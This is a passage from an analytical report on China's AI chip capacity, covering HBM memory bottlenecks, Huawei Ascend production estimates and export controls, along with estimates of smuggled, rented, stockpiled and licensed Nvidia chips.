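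A Chinese EUV machine would remove much of the need for repeated exposures. Building one is very hard because the machine has to hit droplets of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second, gather the resulting light with almost perfect mirrors, and do it all in a vacuum, since air absorbs the light. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. ASML shipped its first test machines in 2006, but chips printed with EUV did not reach the mass market until 2019. China may be quicker because it knows the method works. Epoch AI thinks Chinese machines are unlikely before 2030 and expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade.

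### Memory as the scarcest part

CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest supplier of conventional memory, with 10% of global revenue, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). HBM is harder to make because the manufacturer has to thin the memory dies, run connections through them and stack eight or more without a fault.

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported at the end of August 2026 that CXMT was making small trial batches of HBM3E, the generation that brings in most HBM revenue today. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* adds that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit were testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027. In late October, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that limited production would start within two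 months. Only 20–30% of the chips met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

A modest weakness at each layer can produce a gap this wide. If a stack has eight layers and all the losses occur in stacking, a total yield of 25% means that each layer succeeds 84% of the time, and a total yield of 70% means that each succeeds 96% of the time. CXMT could then nearly triple its output from the same wafers by raising each layer's success rate by 12 percentage points, although outsiders do not know where it actually loses its chips.

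Huawei says it has its own HBM. It promised this memory in September 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*) and now ships it with the Ascend 950. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as Huawei's partner, but The Straits Times notes in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that Huawei has given few details about production. In *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November that the memory had no named source and that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume.

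Some of Huawei's memory may not be HBM in the usual sense. The 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the older 910C. Epoch AI says a purported photograph of it shows memory too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT makes in quantity. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and needs real HBM, which has to come from CXMT, a smaller Chinese maker called XMC, or smuggling.

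In 2025, SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei responded by dividing the work between two chips. It designed the 950PR to read a user's prompt, which takes so much calculation for each byte of data that slow memory does little harm. It designed the 950DT to write the answer, where memory speed matters most. This division lets Huawei ship many more chips, but the total overstates how flexibly they can be used.

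Prices confirm the HBM shortage, and Beijing's trade requests are further evidence of it. Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers buy foreign HBM through unofficial channels at up to several times the normal price, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50%. SemiAnalysis reports that in 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

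CXMT and Huawei will present memory research at a leading chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). The presentations may show how good their designs are, but will give little evidence of how many memory stacks they can make.

### A worked example of the memory limit

The following example estimates how many Ascend chips Huawei could finish in 2027 using only CXMT's memory. It assumes that every chip has two processor dies and four stacks of HBM, like the smaller version of the 950DT.

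1. **Memory wafers.** Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast in which CXMT devotes 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Chips completed in 2027 therefore use wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027, which come to about 385,000 if growth is steady.
2. **Working stacks.** Assume that a wafer holds 500 memory dies and a stack uses eight. Each wafer could then provide about 62 stacks. At a yield of 25%, about 16 of them work, for a total of 6 million.
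3. **Huawei's memory.** Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 70% of CXMT's HBM in 2027, or 4.2 million stacks. At four each, that is enough for about 1 million chips.
4. **Huawei's processors.** Take SMIC's capacity as 60,000 wafers a month and Huawei's share as 43%, and assume that half of that share goes to Ascends. That is about 155,000 wafers a year. With 50 working dies from each and two dies per chip, Huawei has processors for about 3.9 million chips.

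Huawei can finish only about 1 million chips, because it has no memory for the other 2.9 million processors. Doubling SMIC's processor output would not let Huawei finish any more chips of this kind. If CXMT's memory yield matched SK Hynix's 70%, Huawei could finish almost 3 million, and the supply of processors would soon become the limit instead.

More advanced chips need more memory, which will use up part of any improvement in supply. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, has 288 gigabytes, three times as much as the chip in the example, so the same supply would make a third as many chips. Huawei says each generation will double the processing power of the last, so a 970 should have four times that of a 950. Total compute from the same memory would therefore rise by only a third.

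### Packaging and stacked processors

Packaging firms mount the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a densely wired piece of silicon. Packaging is one of the stronger parts of the Chinese industry, and companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience in it. Losses still matter, because a failed package wastes good processors and scarce memory. In part of its model, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, which would reduce the million chips in the example to about 840,000.

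Huawei's plans put increasing demands on these firms. Huawei wants to quadruple processing power between the 950 and the 970, but SMIC's move from N+3 to N+4 should increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both raise the risk of failure.

For the longer term, Huawei is working on LogicFolding, its name for stacking processor dies. Huawei reports that a phone chip introduced in 2026 with this method has 54% more transistors in the same area and uses 41% less power. The first Ascend to use LogicFolding should arrive in 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies, because every layer has to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. The heat from AI chips also makes stacking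 harder.

American controls leave this route fairly open, because China can still import most of the machines that bond one die to another. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. But Nvidia is reportedly planning stacked processors for 2028, on a much denser TSMC process, so stacking may bring Huawei closer to today's Nvidia chips but not to those of 2030.

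### Software and very large systems

How much of a chip's processing power a developer can use depends on the software. Leading AI companies have used Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, for many years, and they find its faults and help to fix them. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

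Running a finished model is easier than training one. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That order is about half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still rely mainly on Nvidia chips for training.

The software gap may narrow fairly quickly. Huawei's chip unit says the barrier has fallen over the past 18 months, as changes in model design have made developers less dependent on CUDA, the Russian technology site ServerNews reports in *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so, but DeepSeek has released tools that make Ascends easier to use. Epoch AI also considers improvement plausible, because a shortage of chips gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to get more from each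 one, and Huawei can learn from their complaints what to fix.

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, while Nvidia's current racks link 72. On paper, the SuperPoD has the processing power of about 4,100 Nvidia H100s, or 25 racks of B200s. Huawei says several such systems can form clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, and eventually a million.

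The number of linked chips exaggerates Huawei's advantage. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a system, and data going to a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement because each token uses only a few of many specialised parts, which developers can spread over many chips, and the messages between them are small. Performance on other work depends largely on whether the software can keep most of the traffic local, and Huawei has not published measurements of how well it does this.

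A good network helps China pool its chips for one large task, but it does not increase the number of chips China has.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2025 Huawei planned the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. A year later it brought forward the main version of the 960, the 960DT. Ma Tong (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Global Times) that the 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and that Huawei plans an upgrade every year until 2029. ServerNews lists a companion chip, the 960PR, for the third quarter of 2027 and the 970 still for 2028.

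The new date matters more for the quality of China's chips than for their quantity. Before Huawei changed its schedule, Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's best chip would have about 17.5 times the processing power of Huawei's in 2027, up from about seven times in 2026. If the 2027 figure compares Nvidia's next chip with the 950, a 960DT with twice the 950's power would reduce the gap to about nine times. But Huawei can't sell many 960DTs until it has memory for them, and only the 970 is likely to approach the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. That would leave Huawei about four years behind Nvidia.

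### How many chips China makes

The main production estimates cover only Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The low official American figure comes from the Commerce Department, as quoted in 2025 by City Journal, a magazine that supports the controls. Huawei's plan for 2026 comes from a Bloomberg report summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Where a source gives only the number of chips, the table converts each 910C to 0.77 H100s and each 950 to 0.5.

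| Year | Estimate | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Commerce Department, in City Journal | 200,000 (910C only) | about 150,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | at least 500,000 |
| 2026 | Huawei's plan, in IEEE ComSoc | 600,000 (910C only) | about 460,000 |
| 2026 | SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
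| 2026 | Epoch AI, all types and sources of memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| 2027 | The worked example above, before packaging losses | about 1 million | about 500,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 covered what SMIC could produce, while SemiAnalysis also counted chips with dies made by TSMC. Even allowing for that difference, SemiAnalysis considered the department's figure much too low, and Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips supports that view.

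SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI largely agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected total production to fall below a million chips because of a shortage of foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million because it also counts 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Only about one in six of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate has Chinese HBM. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will need CXMT's new production just to replace it.

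Even the highest estimate is small compared with American production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of that, or at most 6% at the extremes of the estimates. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would rise to just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's that year. The uncertainty is large, but Epoch AI puts the gap at more than twentyfold even in the case most favourable to Huawei.

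Chinese production could grow much faster after 2028. In an optimistic scenario, where 18 times as many wafers go to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 12 times Huawei's own output that year. China's chip industry would therefore be much stronger during an American slowdown around 2030 than during one in 2027.

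### A large share of a starved market

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Independent forecasts make this believable. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23%. Xu also said, according to ServerNews, that Huawei lacks the capacity to meet even Chinese demand.

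Those shares are a poor measure of total compute. If foreign sales had stopped after 2025 and Chinese companies had made no more chips than before, their share would have risen from 66% to 100% while the country received a third less compute. Chinese production has grown, but part of the gain in market share came from Nvidia's retreat.

Prices are a better sign than market share of whether China has enough chips, because Huawei can win almost the whole Chinese market and still leave Chinese developers short. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60% and blamed tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times. The increase is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's statement in April that China already has enough chips.

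### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics say the export controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, argues that sanctions gave SMIC a captive market. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36% higher than a year earlier, its profit nearly tripled, and its factories ran at almost 94% of capacity. These figures include older chips as well as AI processors, so they overstate what SMIC earned from the controls.

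Huawei's account of its customers supports the critics. Xu concedes that Ascend chips perform less well than imported ones but says buyers can count on the supply. ServerNews traces much of the recent change to April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20. Chinese officials then began pressing companies to switch to domestic chips, and the switch was under way by the time Trump approved the H200 in December. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, another Global Times report, Ma Jingjing (2026) cites industry observers who now consider the switch irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls.

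Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing had decided to replace foreign chips before the controls of October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan. SemiAnalysis thinks that China wants control of every layer from silicon to AI models and would not willingly depend on foreign suppliers. City Journal adds that Huawei and SMIC can't satisfy Chinese demand soon, so they can fill only part of the market that America gives up.

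The timing of investment partly supports each argument. The first fund predates the controls, so they did not start the programme. But the second fund may have been a response to American pressure on Chinese technology companies, which began in 2018 and by then included restrictions on sales to Huawei. Xiang Ligang, the technology commentator who called Amodei's plan contradictory, told the Global Times that sustained investment since 2021 had built up capabilities that China lacked. That investment began before the broad AI chip controls, but after the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC.

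Huawei's own spending is the clearest sign of acceleration. SemiAnalysis estimates that its purchases of chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. The 2024 figure was 27% higher than the year before, which implies that Huawei spent about $5.7 billion in 2023 and that most of the increase came in the first full year after the October 2022 controls. Huawei had other reasons to build factories, including losing TSMC as a supplier, but the controls very likely had some effect. In May 2024 China set up a third national fund, its largest so far at 344 billion yuan, which put about $2 billion into CXMT.

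If China lacks enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), additional investment may not increase its chip output. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had all of SMIC's advanced capacity and enough HBM, instead of about 300,000 with Chinese memory. The larger figure is an upper limit, since SMIC would never give Huawei its whole capacity, and SemiAnalysis openly argues for stricter controls. Even so, the HBM controls seem to have reduced China's chip output so far by much more than its additional investment has increased it.

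The charge is therefore strongest against the ban on finished chips, which gives Huawei customers without hampering its factories, and much weaker against the controls on tools and HBM, which limit what Huawei can deliver to those customers. Washington could in theory allow more chip sales and still withhold the tools and memory. The H200 licences are a small test of that approach, and so far they have not drawn Chinese buyers back. ServerNews reports that the first shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Relaxing the ban would also not undo the investment of 2023 and 2024, because Huawei has already bought the machines.

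## Smuggled, rented, stockpiled and licensed chips

Chinese factories can't meet Chinese demand for AI chips, so the country's developers still rely heavily on foreign ones. They buy smuggled chips, rent chips in other countries, use stocks bought before the rules changed, and import the few advanced models that Washington licenses. The latest estimates for these sources add up to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese companies had made by the end of 2025. Almost half of the 2.2 million is rented, and the rest is already in China. Washington can cut off most of the rentals within months.

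### What the smuggling estimates count

In 2025 two researchers at the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. They multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in restricted chips by the number of chips each might sell in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), their estimate was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. The range is wide because dealers' sales varied from a few dozen chips a month to single orders for thousands.

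Epoch AI combines an estimate based on dealers' sales with a count of chips diverted from the legal supply chain outside China. Indictments and press investigations allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers that figure because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the result to account for undetected smuggling. Counting diverted chips gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and counting dealers' sales gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

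The estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Its median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents implies that about 130,000 from the known cases actually reached China. The total would be only about 160,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, and 1.3 million if they had found 10%.

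Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. In the larger, prosecutors accuse staff of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a go-between that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth arriving there. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the reported buyer, a Bangkok firm, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run all the servers, and that Thailand has only a few hundred. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of this case.

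Smuggled chips are also getting more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but three times as much computing power, because many of the newer chips were Blackwells.

### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis. In November 2026, Dylan Patel and colleagues wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20.

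The industry often describes the size of data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts represents depends on whether the figure includes servers, networking and cooling. An H100 alone draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 2.1 million of them. With the other equipment, each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, which gives 1.1 million. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that OpenAI's data centres use, the number is about 1.4 million. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts it at up to 1.5 million chips. If many of them are Blackwells, which do more computing per watt, the total in H100-equivalents would be higher.

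SemiAnalysis gets the figure from its own model of where chips go, which it sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it. In December it published some supporting evidence from trade statistics. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends its exports. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China.

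Trade figures rarely match exactly, and this category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. SemiAnalysis infers that many are AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. It puts the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 220,000 chips. These would equal 220,000 H100s if they were all H200s, or about 500,000 if they were all B200s. Adding these to Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 gives roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's figure is higher but not wildly so, given that Epoch AI's range reached 1.6 million a year earlier.

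| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, converted from 1.5 gigawatts | To November 2026 | about 1.4 million | none published |

Public records of individual shipments show far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses such records, found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million. It says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. In 2025, people familiar with American investigations doubted that any organised network could supply China with more than 100,000 restricted chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Their doubts look much less justified now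 that prosecutors have brought the Supermicro case, which Epoch AI thinks involved about 80,000 chips on its own.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

It is hard to tell whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented out all its chips or smuggled some of them. According to Grunewald, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. But when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request, it found only about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to have been Blackwells.

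Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not publish a count. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be more than half of the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The $7.5 billion also exceeds the reported value of everything Megaspeed imported, so if both figures are right, other companies must have handled some of the trade. Leong (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*.

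There is also physical evidence, but only of one rack. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a rack of restricted GB300 chips, a type of Blackwell, to a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang. *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, sent the rack to Malaysia under licence as a sample. It remains unclear how it reached China. The rack is good evidence that Blackwells have reached China, but it holds only 72 chips, so it is little help in estimating how many.

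Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Justice Department has since taken over the investigation.

Huang changed his position on smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) reports that he also softened his defence of Megaspeed in written statements that week. On Tuesday he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not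 diverted chips to China. By Thursday he wrote only that he had not believed it was doing so, which could be true even if investigators prove that it was.

According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Because he had strong reason to deny that smuggling happens at all, his acknowledgment makes it hard to dispute, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many chips are smuggled.

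### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Rented chips are probably the largest foreign source and the hardest to count. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents starts with data centres known to serve Chinese companies. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk then adds projects by Tencent and Alibaba, allows for centres elsewhere, and multiplies the result to cover unreported rentals.

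King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China could be renting at most about 9 million H100-equivalents. About 20 million have been sold worldwide since 2022, of which cloud companies and others that might rent them out held about 16 million. King reaches 9 million by subtracting the chips reserved for leading American laboratories and those not for rent. Public reports support a figure of at least 670,000, and she thinks the true number is probably close to that.

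Much of this capacity is in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis counted about three gigawatts of data centres under construction there in early 2025, as much as Meta had worldwide a year earlier. Parekh cites a Wall Street Journal report that these sites became a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies.

The time data takes to travel between China and rented chips abroad probably doesn't matter much for large training runs. During training, chips mainly exchange data with others in the same building, and engineers can start and monitor the run from far away. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for such runs, because of this delay. One of its readers objected that the delay should not matter much, and thinks Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

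Data centres have until February 2027 to comply with the November rule, but some businesses have already reacted. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the South Korean business publication Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article, adds that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, that would rent about 160,000 chips for three years.

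These reports concern new orders and future contracts more than chips that Chinese companies already use, and nobody has yet shown that a Chinese laboratory has lost its existing rentals. But a shortage of compute would hurt these laboratories. Leong's guest, Jing Yang of The Information, argues that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, now have money for more compute than they can get.

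SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home and use chips abroad to serve customers. That fits the November rule, which still allows small rentals at separate sites. The laboratories would then need the best chips they have in China, including smuggled ones, for training.

Before the rule, Patel and colleagues argued that letting Chinese laboratories rent chips had advantages: American companies earned the profits, Washington could monitor the work and cut off access almost instantly, and China had slightly less reason to use its own chips. During a slowdown, Washington could offer access in return for Chinese restraint and withdraw it if China cheated. The case-by-case licences in the November rule preserve some of that leverage, but only if the government is prepared to grant them.

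### Stockpiles bought before each rule

Chinese companies often had time to buy chips before Washington closed a gap in its export rules. Nvidia sold them about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s in the year between the rules of October 2022 and those of October 2023. They then bought many H20s until April 2025. These purchases, with earlier A100s and a few AMD chips, make up the 463,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts as bought legally.

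Huawei also got processors from TSMC, even though American rules forbade TSMC to make them for Huawei. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim says a Chinese front company for Huawei obtained about 3 million dies, and he calls this a massive failure by TSMC to check its customer. By ChinaTalk's figures, an Ascend 910B, which has one die, is equivalent to about a third of an H100, so 3 million dies would equal about a million H100s, which matches Heim's estimate.

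Huawei had not turned all of those dies into chips by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910B chips and 650,000 910C chips, which have two dies each. Together these chips need 1.9 million dies, some of which SMIC made. Packaging losses probably account for some of the difference, and a shortage of memory may account for more.

Huawei also had a chance to stockpile memory, because news of the December 2024 controls on HBM leaked that July. Heim thought Chinese companies used the intervening months to buy enough for the next few years. In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI instead assumes that the company used much of its stock in 2025 and will finish it in 2026. Most of what remained was an older type of Samsung memory that does not fit the Ascend 950DT, so Huawei can use it only in older chips.

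A stockpile of finished chips also loses value, even if every chip keeps working. The 463,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally were about 2.3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will make up 0.9% after one year and 0.15% after three. They will also cost more per calculation to run than newer chips. Some of the stockpiled chips will fail, and Nvidia will not service smuggled ones.

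Chipmaking tools are different because they produce new chips every month. At the rates assumed earlier for Huawei's Ascend 950, a wafer yields 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips, each equivalent to half an H100. Tools that process 1,000 wafers a month, about 2% of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, could therefore produce the equivalent of 150,000 H100s a year. Over three years that would be 450,000, about as much as all the chips China bought legally. Better chip designs would increase the computing power produced with the same tools.

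There is no good public count of the tools that Chinese companies bought before controls took effect, and a memory shortage limits what they can produce for now. But waiting helps a country that has stockpiled tools and mostly hurts one that has stockpiled chips.

### Few licensed sales, and Beijing's part in that

Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in December 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the following April that Nvidia had earned nothing from these sales, according to the newsletter AI Central. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had been delivered. In July three more companies received approval, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports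 that deliveries had begun by the time Jeffrey Kessler testified that month. Kessler said very few chips had been shipped, and according to Quaggin he was referring to Hong Kong as well as mainland China.

Sales then picked up a little. In November Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the policy changed. Washington might allow far more. King says licences reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 chips, so ten customers could buy 750,000.

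Beijing's resistance probably explains most of the difference. Jowi Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware early in the year, described H200s held at the Chinese border and companies considering the black market instead. It was unclear whether Beijing meant to ban the chips for good or to use them in negotiations with Trump. China had similarly restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own ban in July 2025.

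China has reasons to refuse H200s. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, describes a fear that buying them would make China dependent on a supply that Washington could cut off. Tom's Hardware suggests that slow import approvals may also give Chinese chipmakers time to win customers.

American policy is partly to blame. ETO cites Reuters reports that H200 sales repeatedly stalled or shrank even after formal approval, and Washington attached demanding conditions to the sales. But ten companies had permission by May and had received nothing, while smugglers were still finding buyers for American chips. Chinese developers clearly wanted more American chips than their government would let them import.

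Low sales so far are therefore a poor guide to sales during a slowdown. If Beijing thought it had a rare chance to catch up, it could tell customs to let the chips through. Washington would then have to decide whether to withdraw the licences.

### Adding up the foreign supply

The table uses Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, ChinaTalk's for rentals and legal purchases, and Grunewald's for the H200. Most of the figures are for the end of 2025, so the table probably understates smuggling to date.

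| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Could Washington close it quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | No, it could only slow new shipments |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Yes, mostly within months |
| Bought before the rules changed | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | No, China already has them |
| Licensed H200s | 40,000 | none published | Yes, for new sales |
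| Total | about 2.2 million | 1.3–4.0 million | |

The range for the total is the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. If the errors are independent, the range is closer to 1.6–3.4 million. Using SemiAnalysis's figure for smuggling instead of Epoch AI's would raise the central total to about 2.9 million.

The table leaves out the TSMC dies and foreign memory inside Huawei's chips, because ChinaTalk already counts those chips as Chinese. To measure how much China depends on foreign factories, one could move up to 700,000 H100-equivalents from the Chinese total to the foreign one, without changing the overall total. The table may also count Megaspeed's missing chips twice, as both rented and smuggled, which would overstate the total by at most 111,000.

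Washington could remove nearly half of this supply by ending rentals. Rentals are easier to stop than smuggling because data centres are large, they need new chips and loans, and their owners have more to lose than small dealers. Smuggled chips are small and valuable, and closing one route makes the others more profitable. After Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in about three months, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI. A strict ban on rentals might also increase smuggling.

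### The supply after one year and after three

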